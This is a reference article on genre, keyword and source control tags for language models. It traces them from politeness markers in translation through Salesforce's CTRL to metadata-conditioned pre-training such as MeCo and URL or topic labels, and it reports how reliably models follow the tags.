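# Genre and keyword control tags for language models: how they work and how reliably they are followed

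## What a control tag is and what it means to follow one

A control tag is a short label, such as a genre, a topic or a list of keywords, that someone puts in front of a language model's input so that the text the model writes will match it. Older papers call it a control code. Control tags are one tool in the wider field of controllable text generation. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives a condition, often with some opening text, and its output should satisfy the condition while still being fluent and sensible. The condition is the property the tag names, such as horror as the genre or "lantern" as a word to include.

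An invented example shows the task. A story opens with the sentence "When Marta reached the boathouse, the door was already open." Three different tags could lead to these continuations:

| Tag | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Genre: horror | The floor was wet. Bare footprints led in from the water, and none led out again. |
| Genre: comedy | Inside, her brother was trying to persuade a swan to leave, and had got as far as offering it his lunch. |
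| Keywords: lantern, ferry, receipt | A lantern still burned on the workbench. Under it she found a receipt for a ferry that had stopped running in March. |

Nothing in the opening sentence favours the swan over the footprints, so the model's choice between them must come from the tag. A reader can check the last row by searching for three words, but judging the other two requires an opinion about what horror and comedy are. Someone might well find the receipt for a vanished ferry a little frightening too.

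### What a tag changes in the arithmetic

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far it computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A separate procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole text then follows from the chain rule:

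$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is a text of $n$ tokens, $x_i$ is the token in position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to the tokens that came next in the training text.

A tag $c$ changes the formula in one place. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write it, as most of the field does, as

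$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Because $c$ appears in every factor, the probability of every token depends on it. When the tag is text at the start of the input, the model needs no extra component to handle it, because the tag is processed like the rest of the context. In a hypothetical example, a model might give "wet" a probability of 0.02 after "The floor was" with no tag, and 0.15 with the horror tag.

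This kind of shift in probability doesn't guarantee that the output will follow the tag. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, point out that conditional models set no hard limits on their output, and that requested keywords can get lost, especially when there are several. As a rough example, suppose "lantern" has a 0.001 chance of appearing at each position in a 100-token passage. It will then appear in about 10% of passages. If a keyword tag raises that chance twentyfold, to 0.02, the share rises to 87%. With three such keywords, independent of one another, only about 65% of passages contain them all. In real models the chance isn't constant and can rise while a word is still missing, but the word can still be left out.

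### Conditions to check and conditions to judge

A program can check for a keyword by matching strings, though someone has to settle details such as whether "lanterns" counts as "lantern". A passage that merely lists the required keywords also passes this check. Genre is harder to check because it is a matter of degree. A story can be slightly or thoroughly a horror story, and deciding takes a human judge or a classifier, a second model that assigns labels to texts. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) similarly used exact matching to score keywords and length, and a trained classifier to score sentiment and style.

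The literature calls the two kinds of condition "hard" and "soft", but it also uses those words for how strictly a method enforces a condition. Liang and colleagues call control over vocabulary and structure "hard" and control over style, sentiment or topic "soft". For Gârbacea and Mei, a hard-constrained system must include the keywords, while a soft-constrained one only favours them. A keyword list in a control tag is therefore hard by Liang and colleagues' definition and soft by Gârbacea and Mei's. Calling the two kinds of condition "checkable" and "graded" avoids this confusion.

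An early experiment shows both kinds. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained a model on about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews, each labeled for six properties. One property was personal voice, defined as the presence of "I" or "my". When they requested it, 100% of the generated sentences contained one of those words. To test another property, professional style, they showed annotators 1,000 pairs of generated sentences, one requested as professional and one as non-professional, and asked which came from a professional critic. The majority vote was right for 72.1% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

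Neither figure applies directly to tags in general. "I" and "my" are among the most common words in film reviews, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well a model would follow a rare keyword. The lower score partly reflects the training labels, which recorded who had written a review, and a critic can write a plain sentence. Ficler and Goldberg found that in many of the pairs that misled the annotators, either sentence could have passed for either style.

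Fixing a threshold makes a graded condition checkable. Ficler and Goldberg defined a "descriptive" sentence as one with at least 35% adjectives, and 85.7% of the sentences generated on request met that threshold. But this figure measures adjective use, and a reader may have meant something else by "descriptive". Genre has the same problem, which affects how researchers measure adherence.

### Where a tag gets its meaning

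A string such as "Genre: horror" has no effect until something links it to a kind of text. This can happen at four points.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. If developers put a label in front of each document at this stage, the model learns what follows the label just as it learns what follows any other words.

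Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can add new labels to a model that has already been trained. Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin did this with seven openly available chat models in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026). They wrapped each training utterance in a bracketed label for its level of English or its emotional tone, and trained only small add-on components, which reduces the computing needed.

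Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on ordinary-language requests paired with suitable answers. An instruction-tuned model can interpret "Genre: horror" without having seen that exact label, because it has learned what people want when they use the word "horror".

Decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from the computed probabilities, comes last and leaves the model as it is. A common version divides the model's score $s_i$ for each token by a "temperature" $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

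$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

A low temperature shifts probability toward the tokens the model already favours. This helps when a tag has made a fitting token the most likely one, but hurts when the tag has raised it only to second place, where greedy decoding never picks it. Decoding can also enforce a condition from outside the model. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, describe weighted decoding, in which a scoring function estimates how likely each candidate token is to lead to text that meets the condition, and the decoder adjusts the model's probabilities accordingly. Here the tag is a setting for the scoring function, and the model itself need not be able to interpret it.

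### From politeness markers to tagged models

Style control predates neural text generation. In the 1990s, researchers proposed politeness settings for rule-based translation programs, and commercial systems later adopted them. From 2012 on, other researchers proposed giving neural language models extra information such as topic or genre. Control markers were first placed in the text itself for translation. German has a familiar and a polite "you" and English has only one, so an English sentence often doesn't show which to use. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) used grammatical rules to label the German side of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles, then added a politeness marker to the end of the English sentence.

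Sennrich and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 sentences that contained "you". Without a marker, 351 translations were polite and 1,471 familiar; the rest had no form of address. With the polite marker, 1,728 were polite and 64 were still familiar. Those exceptions tended to have strong cues in the source. "You foolish boy", for example, came out in the familiar form with either marker, so they called their markers "only soft constraints". In training, they left the marker off half of the labelled sentences so that the model would also work without one. They also put random markers on neutral sentences so that it would learn to ignore irrelevant markers.

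Other translation systems soon used such tags for other properties. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) put a marker at the beginning of the sentence to set the target language. In *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), Kobus, Crego and Senellart used labels closer to genre, for medical, literary, news, parliamentary, tourism and computing texts. Compared with no marker, a single marker per sentence improved results in some domains and worsened them in others. Attaching the label to every word improved results in all six.

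Kobus and colleagues then deliberately gave the model wrong labels. For computing texts, the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, fell by 10 to 14 points from 54.6. For news texts given the parliamentary label, it fell by less than one point. So the model was using the label, and a wrong label lowered the score more when the two kinds of text were less alike.

*Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of controlling the length of summaries. One changed only the decoding, for instance by preventing the model from ending a summary before the desired length. The other trained the model with the length as an additional input, given either once at the start or as a running count of the space left. The trained versions did better on summaries of 50 or 75 bytes, but at 30 bytes the ban on early stopping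 was competitive. Neither approach put the length in the input as text.

In *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017) put markers in front of the article to specify the summary's length, the publication whose style it should have, and a person or place it should mention. The last is an early relative of the keyword tag. In training, Fan and colleagues chose names that appeared in the human summary but that an ordinary model had left out, so that the marker always added information the model lacked. With markers taken from the human summaries, the score for overlap with those summaries rose from 37.7 to 39.2 with the length marker and to 38.2 with the name marker, but did not change with the style marker. The style marker may have had little effect, or word overlap may be a poor measure of style.

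Ficler and Goldberg's film-review model, from the same year, uses the same formula. It received its six conditions as a list of numbers at every step instead of as a tag in front. They also measured how much the conditions helped the model, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity was 24.4 without conditions and 23.3 with the right ones. Reversing the label for personal voice raised it to 27.5, while reversing sentiment gave 24.3, about the same as having no conditions. This shows that the model relied much more on the personal-voice label than on the sentiment label.

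In 2019, researchers began applying the method to large general-purpose architectures. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained Grover, a news-writing model with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on articles preceded by their web domain, date, authors and headline. They dropped fields at random, and dropped all of them in 35% of cases, so that Grover could also write without any. A few months later, in *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) extended the idea beyond news by training a model with a source label on every text.

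### Tags and requests in ordinary language

A fixed tag works only if training or decoding has given it a meaning, and the list of such tags is finite. A request in ordinary language, such as "write this as a horror story and mention a lantern", draws on everything the model has learned about those words. Zhou and colleagues built their method on this difference. They took ordinary sentences, automatically identified the conditions each one met, and wrote those conditions as instructions, with several wordings for each type of condition. A user could then describe a new kind of condition without retraining the model, or join two conditions with "and".

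*Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (2022) posed the same task with control codes and with instructions. It called the instructions closer to real use and kept the codes mainly for comparison with earlier work. Ashok and Póczos noted that by 2024 the most widely used commercial products all relied on some form of instruction tuning, so most users now type requests. They also found that a plain request beat the dedicated control methods on most tasks. For positive sentiment, human raters gave one instruction-tuned model 8.1 out of 10 after a plain request and about 7.5 when a specialised decoding method steered it. The margin of error was half a point and the models are now old, but the direction was consistent across tasks.

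The two forms overlap. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) includes a prompt template for requesting a fluent English story with a given beginning from an instruction-tuned model. The template has blanks for the property and its value, and filling them with "sentiment" and "positive" is much like choosing a tag.

Researchers still turn written instructions into tags. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes tokens trained to reproduce the effect of a written instruction. One copy of the model receives the prompt with the instruction, and another receives the prompt followed by only the new token. The training objective is to bring the second copy's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the first's. Another token, trained the same way, combines two conditions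 as the word "and" would.

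## CTRL: a model trained with a source label on every text

The research group at the software company Salesforce released CTRL (Conditional Transformer Language model) in September 2019. It had 1.63 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Keskar and colleagues called it the largest language model publicly released up to then. It is still the simplest example of what labelled pre-training does, though it is small and old by current standards. Every sequence of text in its training data began with a label for its source, so unlike Grover and the politeness-tagged translation model, CTRL was never trained on unlabelled text.

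### From raw text to labelled sequences

Keskar and colleagues collected 180 GB of text. It included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon product reviews, news articles, a large set of web pages and posts from 45 forums on the discussion site Reddit. They also added translated sentences and pairs of questions and answers. Nobody had to read the texts to label them, since each came with a website, a forum name or a star rating that could serve as a control code. The preparation then went roughly as follows:

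1. They split the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 250,000, some four times the usual size, so that most common words were single tokens.
2. They treated the data as one long stream and inserted secondary codes where these belonged, often at the start of a document. A review got "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0, a Reddit post got "Title:" and "Text:", and a web page got its address.
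3. They cut the stream into sequences of 256 tokens for one version of the model and 512 for another.
4. They put the code for the source, which they called the domain code, at the front of every sequence as its first token.

Removing sequences with more than two unknown tokens, and storing the rest in a compressed format, brought the total down to 140 GB.

The two kinds of code work differently in long documents. With a sequence length of 256, a 600-token horror story from Reddit spans three sequences. All three start with "Horror", but only the first contains "Title:". The domain code therefore accompanies every token of the story during training, while a secondary code accompanies only the tokens that follow it in the same sequence.

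Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = -\sum_{k=1}^{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i^k \mid x_{<i}^k, c^k)$$

Here $D$ is the set of training sequences, $x_i^k$ is token $i$ of sequence $k$, $c^k$ is that sequence's domain code, and $\theta$ is the set of model parameters. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. The model can lower its loss by using the code wherever it helps to predict the next token. The code is the only information available for predicting the first token of a sequence. But the loss has no term for how frightening a horror story is, or for whether a finished text suits its code.

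The domain code appears only to the right of the conditioning bar, so the model conditions on it but never has to predict it. Secondary codes are part of $x$, so the model learns to predict them as well as condition on them.

### What the codes do in the published samples

Keskar and colleagues generated text by picking the highest-scoring token at each step, after dividing the score of any token already in the output by about 1.2 to discourage repetition. A given code and prompt therefore always produce the same text.

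The CTRL paper shows how the model continued the words "A knife" under two control codes. Under "Horror", it wrote about a scream and a spider digging into a woman's foot. Under "Reviews", it wrote "is a tool and this one does the job well", then added "Rating: 4.0" by itself and began another review, by a customer whose husband cuts up his own meat. When the opening words were "My neighbor is", the "Relationships" code produced a complaint about a jerk, and the "Legal" code produced a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool.

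Secondary codes narrowed the output further. Given "Reviews", a rating of 5.0 and no other prompt, CTRL generated a review praising a hair product for leaving curls soft but not greasy. With a rating of 1.0, it generated a complaint about a flimsy case and a screen protector that didn't fit.

Web addresses gave the finest control. During training, each page's address came before its text, so the model could learn how parts of an address relate to what follows. Keskar and colleagues invented addresses on CNN's site ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. The 2007 address produced a story about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, the 2014 address one about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and the 2018 address one about Donald Trump and Theresa May. The stories matched the dates roughly but contained errors. The 2007 address was dated September, but Blair had left office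 in June. The 2018 story announced a first meeting between Trump and May, who had already met the year before.

Other parts of a web address had similar effects. When the address contained an invented headline about a "star", CTRL wrote about astronomy if the site was CNN's and about an actress in Manhattan if it was an entertainment site.

Two further samples combined codes in new ways. In the first, the prompt was "Diet", the code for a forum about low-carbohydrate eating, followed by an English sentence about losing ten kilograms and a marker for its German translation. CTRL continued with alternating English and German lines about the weight loss. The translation data consisted of shuffled single lines, and Keskar and colleagues attribute the connected conversation to the diet forum, whose posts ran over several lines. In the second sample, "Politics" followed by a French title produced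 a French post about American immigration policy, although Keskar and colleagues found no French text of this kind under that code in the training data.

### Working backward from a text to its source

CTRL estimates how probable a text is under each code. Bayes' rule reverses this and estimates how probable each code is for a given text:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

The first factor comes from running the text through the model once with each domain code. The second, the prior, is the probability assigned to each source before looking at the text. Keskar and colleagues used a uniform prior, which gives every code the same probability, because they found that a prior based on each source's share of the training data weighted the large sources too heavily.

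The effect is easy to calculate for an example in the instructions published with the model's code, where Keskar and colleagues give perplexities for the sentence "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent". Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so for $n$ tokens $p(x \mid c)$ is the perplexity raised to the power $-n$. The table below is based on a count of eight tokens and includes only the three codes with the lowest perplexity. Its last column uses an invented prior of 10% for Legal, 70% for Finance and 20% for Saving.

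| Code | Perplexity | $p(x \mid c)$ relative to Legal | $p(c \mid x)$, uniform prior | $p(c \mid x)$, invented prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 21.2 | 1.00 | 71% | 30% |
| Finance | 24.6 | 0.30 | 21% | 63% |
| Saving | 27.9 | 0.11 | 8% | 7% |

Under the invented prior Finance comes first only because it is the larger source, although the sentence fits Legal better.

Small details of the text can change the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the top three sources were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, they were the forums for simple explanations, science and unpopular opinions, in that order. Salesforce's announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, explains that the full stop makes the words a complete statement, while without it they could be the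 start of a longer sentence.

The full stop counts as a token in the formula, so adding it multiplies each source's score by the probability that the sentence ends there in that source. Suppose an unfinished sentence scores 1.5 for the explanation forum and 1 for the unpopular-opinion forum. If the probability that the sentence ends there is 0.1 in the first forum and 0.3 in the second, the full stop changes the scores to 0.15 and 0.30, and the unpopular-opinion forum now ranks higher.

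Keskar and colleagues warn that attribution doesn't measure truth. The science forum is among the top three codes for both "Global warming is a lie" and "Global warming is a real phenomenon", with or without a full stop. For "I love God", the second-best code after Christianity was Atheism, presumably because people on both forums write about God. The method can only rank codes from CTRL's own list, so even a text unlike anything in the training data gets a ranking. The calculation compares labels and can't trace a sentence to the documents behind it, so Salesforce overstated what the method does when it described it as a way to find the data that most influenced a generated text.

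### Testing the claim of control

Keskar and colleagues wrote that control codes "allow for predictable variation in generation". Their evidence is a few tables of samples that they selected. They don't report how many texts they generated for each code, how many failed to match it, or what readers thought of the texts. The samples show that a code can redirect a text, but not how often it does. A few months later, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues measured CTRL's control of topic in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019).

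*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), by a Salesforce team that included three of CTRL's five authors, reported a harder test. CTRL continued 50 passages from the beginnings of book chapters, using the code for either a five-star or a one-star Amazon review. Annotators rated how positive each continuation was on a scale from 1 to 5. The continuations scored 2.86 with the five-star code and 2.90 with the one-star code, so the choice of code had no useful effect on tone. Continuations from GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model of similar size, scored 3.18 without a code.

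One pair of outputs shows how little the rating changed the text. The prompt was a scene in an office, and the first six full sentences of the two continuations were identical. The five-star version then continued with the question "What did you do to make your life so miserable?"

The codes did make continuations more likely to resemble Amazon reviews, which was not the intended effect. Annotators thought that 29% of the five-star continuations and 32% of the one-star continuations resembled Amazon reviews, compared with 8% for GPT-2 XL. In one case, a science-fiction opening under the one-star code continued as a story for a while, then turned into a reader's comment on how depressing the book was. The model then wrote "Rating: 4.0", contradicting the one-star code.

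This test was unfavourable because CTRL had learned its ratings from product reviews and the prompts were fiction, so it doesn't show that the ratings fail on reviews. But a user who saw only the original samples might reasonably have expected "Rating: 5.0" to mean "positive" anywhere. Krause and colleagues also tried "Books Rating:" to combine the book code with the rating. The positive and negative versions were usually identical for several sentences, and the researchers noticed no difference in mood. So the successful mixtures of diet with translation and politics with French don't show that codes combine in general.

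### A code names a source

These results make more sense once the codes are read as names of data sources. "Horror" marks text from one forum, and what the model learned from it is what text from that forum is like. The word chosen for a code can be a poor guide to this:

| Code | Source of the text behind it |
|---|---|
| Horror | r/nosleep, a Reddit forum for frightening stories told in the first person as if true |
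| Legal | r/legaladvice, where people describe their legal problems and ask for help |
| Opinion | r/changemyview, where people post a view and invite others to argue against it |
| Diet | r/keto, about one low-carbohydrate diet |
| Alone | r/childfree, for people who don't want children |
| Books | Project Gutenberg |
| Reviews | Amazon product reviews |

The "Legal" tag will probably produce a post from a worried tenant, even if the user wants a legal notice. "Horror" suits a first-person account of something frightening in the yard, but is a less obvious choice for a third-person Gothic tale. The word "Alone" has little to do with the source it labels.

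Texts from one source also share features unrelated to their topic. In the instructions Keskar and colleagues published with the code, samples for the running, fitness and saving forums all end with an "Edit" line thanking readers for their replies, though nobody had replied. Several of the CNN samples begin with "JUST WATCHED" and "MUST WATCH", labels from the site's video player. Reproducing such features is correct if the aim is to predict text from these sources, but they are clutter for a user who wanted a news story.

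A control code can bring attitudes with it in the same way. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested language models for social bias with 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia. They ran CTRL with three codes: "Wikipedia", "Opinion" and "Thoughts", the last named for a Reddit forum for passing ideas. The two Reddit codes, "Opinion" and "Thoughts", produced more text with strongly positive or negative sentiment, and the researchers suggested that the social-media training data was the reason. On openings about African Americans, a classifier found a negative attitude toward the person in 25% of continuations under "Wikipedia", 34% under "Opinion" and 32% under "Thoughts". The figures for European Americans were almost the same, so the code made a larger difference than the group in this test.

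The prompts came from Wikipedia and so fitted the "Wikipedia" code best, which may explain some of the gap. Text generated under that code also skewed male. Dhamala and colleagues used openings about professions and counted the texts that their measures classed as male or female. Averaged over the professions, the ratio of male to female texts was 2.94 under "Wikipedia", 2.15 under "Thoughts" and 1.85 under "Opinion", compared with 2.29 for the original Wikipedia sentences.

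Another experiment by Krause and colleagues gives the best evidence that a single code mixes a property with its source. They trained a smaller model on film reviews, with one code for positive reviews and one for negative. When this model continued the book openings directly, annotators thought 61% of the positive texts and 65% of the negative ones resembled film reviews.

They then used the same model only to score candidate tokens in weighted decoding with GPT-2 XL. Each score, calculated with Bayes' rule, measured how much more likely the positive code was than the negative one, or the reverse. A word like "cinematic" is common under both codes, so it favors neither, while words of praise or blame are more common under one of them. With this method, the share of texts that resembled film reviews fell to 2% for positive and 7% for negative. Control of tone also improved, with the positivity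 score rising from 3.36 to 3.65 for positive texts and falling from 2.15 to 1.98 for negative ones.

### Why users could not add a code

CTRL came with just over 50 codes, and Dathathri and colleagues pointed out that its developers had to choose them before training. Five of the seven topics Dathathri's team wanted to test had a matching code, but "Military" and "Space" did not.

A user could still type "Space" at the front of the input. The word was in the vocabulary and appeared inside many training texts, but it had never been the first token of thousands of sequences from one source, so training had not linked it in that position to any kind of document. Krause and colleagues tried three untrained codes like this with the opening "In a shocking finding". The "Space" text began with the human body surviving in space and drifted to why people get sick on holiday. The "Education" text went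 from overweight children to an atheist inviting questions. The "History" text included a question about why people eat every day and ended in a string of "ha ha".

CTRL also had no mode for generating text without a control code. Keskar and colleagues advised users who got nonsense to check that their first token was a valid code, and suggested "Links", the code for general web pages, to anyone with no preference. The example code for CTRL in Transformers, a widely used software library, still checks that the first token is a valid code.

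Web addresses were a partial way around this. Users could make up addresses, and the model could draw on what it had learned about the site, section, date and headline words. A CNN address with "space" in it was therefore a better way to request text about space than a new code. However, the address also made the output resemble a CNN page, and it didn't help with properties that addresses don't normally show, such as how frightening a story is.

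To add a real code, someone had to fine-tune the model on suitable texts with the new code in front. Keskar and colleagues released software for this on 25 September 2019, but not the original training data. The original training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores built for machine learning, though fine-tuning on a small collection needs far less computation. Developers who pre-train a model from scratch can choose their labels in advance, as several later did.

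## Source, topic and quality labels in later pre-training

After CTRL, most developers continued to pre-train their models on unlabelled text and taught them to follow requests later, through instruction tuning. Labels returned to pre-training in 2025, when research teams found that putting one in front of each training document could help a model learn more from the same amount of text. Control over the output was now a secondary benefit.

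The case for labels starts from the variety of web data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pages about Apple's Tim Cook, one a joke ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and another a biography. Ordinary training treats the two alike, so the model has to infer the kind of page from the words alone. The page's web address would show the model which kind it is from the start. Most large web collections already store the addresses, so no one has to create these labels.

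### MeCo: web addresses first, then a phase without them

Gao and colleagues called their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Metadata is information about a document, such as its source. For the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" precedes each document. The training loss covers only the document's tokens, so the model conditions on the address without having to predict it, as with CTRL's domain codes. For the last 10%, the "cooldown", the model trains on documents without addresses, while the other training settings continue as before.

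In the main test, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text, then tested them without addresses on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, with five solved examples in each prompt. The MeCo model averaged 56.7% and an ordinary model 55.7%. A second ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, which is the basis for the claim that MeCo saves 33% of the data.

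One point is a small gain, and it was unevenly spread. The score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose by 5.2 points and accounts for more than half of the average gain, while three of the ten scores fell. Gao and colleagues could afford only one full run per setting. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run with different data, and the average varied by only about 0.1 points, but this leaves out any variation from the first nine tenths. The best evidence that the gain is real is that it appeared in every comparison they made across model sizes and data sets:

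| Parameters | Training text | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | DCLM (the filtered web text) | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | DCLM, half as many tokens | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 (an older web collection) | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb (another web collection) | 53.2 | 54.0 |

When Gao and colleagues skipped the cooldown, keeping the addresses to the end of training, and then tested the model without them, its average score fell to 50.3%, well below ordinary training. Its score on everyday reasoning questions fell from 64.8% to 37.2%. CTRL had the same weakness because it had never processed text without a code. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training also prevented the drop, giving an average of 56.4%. A 20% cooldown worked as well as a 10% one, but with a 30%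 cooldown the average fell slightly to 56.2%.

### Why random strings work as well as addresses

Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's address with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", using the same string for every document from that site. The average stayed at 56.7%. Meaningless labels therefore speed up learning too, as long as they show which documents belong together.

Labels that grouped the documents less precisely helped less. With only the ending of the address, such as "org", the average was 56.2%. Grouping documents by content, using short topic labels written by another language model, such as "Technology leader biography", worked about as well as grouping them by site, with an average of 56.6%. But these labels aren't practical, because writing them took about as much computing as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

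It is still unclear why grouping helps. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or the labels may help it form a better-organised internal representation of the data.

Readable labels still have an advantage for control. As with CTRL, a user can make up an address, such as "factquizmaster.com", and expect it to have some effect. An invented random string would give the model no information about what kind of text to produce.

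### Choosing an address when generating

The addresses still worked as control tags after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues made up an address to suit each test, without trying alternatives, and put it before the questions. This raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

The choice of address mattered more when the prompt had no solved examples. Gao and colleagues compared a trivia site, Fact Monster, with 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts:

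| Address in front of the question | Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 |

The trivia address may help partly because it signals that a question with a short factual answer is coming. Solved examples would signal this too, which would explain why the effect shrinks when the prompt includes five of them.

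To measure toxicity, Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them with a toxic-comment classifier. Putting "en.wikipedia.org" in front of the text lowered the average toxicity of both models, but more so for the MeCo model. With the address, the MeCo model's average toxicity was several times lower than that of an ordinary model without it.

This was an easy test for a control tag because the models were given only the address as a prompt, and a model that starts an encyclopedia article from scratch will rarely write an insult. The result doesn't show how much the address would help if the prompt also contained an angry forum post.

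### Labels that speed up training and labels that steer

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label under the same conditions, training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. One model received each page's full web address, another a score for its educational quality, and a third its topic and format, such as "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article". The 24 topics and 24 formats allowed 576 combinations. Format is close to what this reference calls genre.

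They left the label empty for 10% of the documents throughout training instead of using a cooldown. They tested the models without labels on nine sets of questions. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% and the ordinary model 46.7%. The address model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score. Models trained with quality scores or topic-and-format labels showed no such gain, averaging 46.6% and 46.7%.

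The benefit of addresses almost vanished when the prompt had no solved examples (46.9% against 46.7%). Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also trained a model with MeCo's cooldown and found no gain, with an average of 46.7% even with five examples. They suggest that differences in the data, the model or the testing software may explain the result. The two teams agree that addresses can speed up learning, but how much depends on the setup.

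The order of the labels changed when the researchers used them for control. They put the label in front of the prompt and also tried amplifying its effect during decoding. At each step, the model scores every possible next token with and without the label. The decoder then multiplies the difference by a factor $\gamma$ and adds it to the scores without the label. The label has no effect when $\gamma$ is 0, its normal effect when $\gamma$ is 1, and an exaggerated effect when $\gamma$ is above 1.

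They gave the models 50 prompts about health and 50 about history, with suitable labels, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the continuations from 1 to 10:

| Prompts and label | No label | Label in front ($\gamma = 1$) | Amplified label ($\gamma = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, web address | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 |
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| History, web address | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 |
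| History, topic and format | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |

Topic-and-format labels did not speed up training, but they gave the highest ratings when amplified. Simply putting a label in front of the prompt, as a user of control tags would, made little difference. GPT-4o rated the text on whether it was coherent, correct, reasonable and relevant, not on whether it followed the label. The prompts were already about health or history, so a continuation could score well by following the prompt alone.

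The researchers tested a mismatched label by combining the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with "Topic: Fashion & Beauty, Format: Personal Blog". Without the label, the model wrote that Caesar was trying to become king. With the label at normal strength, it wrote that the assassins feared for their power, then moved on to Roman tunics and dress codes. With the label amplified to $\gamma = 2$, it gave the cause as "his taste in makeup", and at $\gamma = 4$ it wrote that he "wore too much jewelry". At normal strength, the label changed the topic only after the model had completed the opening sentence. Amplifying the label changed the topic within that sentence but made the text less accurate.

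Amplified web addresses had similar effects on how the model continued the opening "Paris is known for". With the address of a medical news site, the model praised the city's medical excellence and wrongly credited it with the discovery of insulin, made in Toronto, and of X-rays, made in Würzburg. With Reddit's address, it wrote in a chatty tone about food, nightlife and a supposed community of people who act out scenes from French films.

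### Fine and coarse labels, before and after the text

Topic labels helped in MeCo but not in the second study. MeCo's labels were free-form descriptions of each document, while the second study sorted all its documents into 576 classes. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference in detail explained the different results, using the same model size and data as the second study.

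Each label had a coarse and a fine version. The coarse quality score was 3, 4 or 5, and the fine one was a two-digit number from 25 to 50. For topic and format, the coarse label was one of the 576 combinations, and the fine label was a language model's own description of the document, such as "video games, forum thread". The researchers also tried putting the label after the document instead of in front. The loss covered the label only when it came after, so the model had to predict it from the text it had just processed.

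The table gives the average scores on nine sets of questions, with no label at test time. Ordinary training scored 46.7.

| Label | In front of the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, coarse | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, fine | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 | 47.3 |

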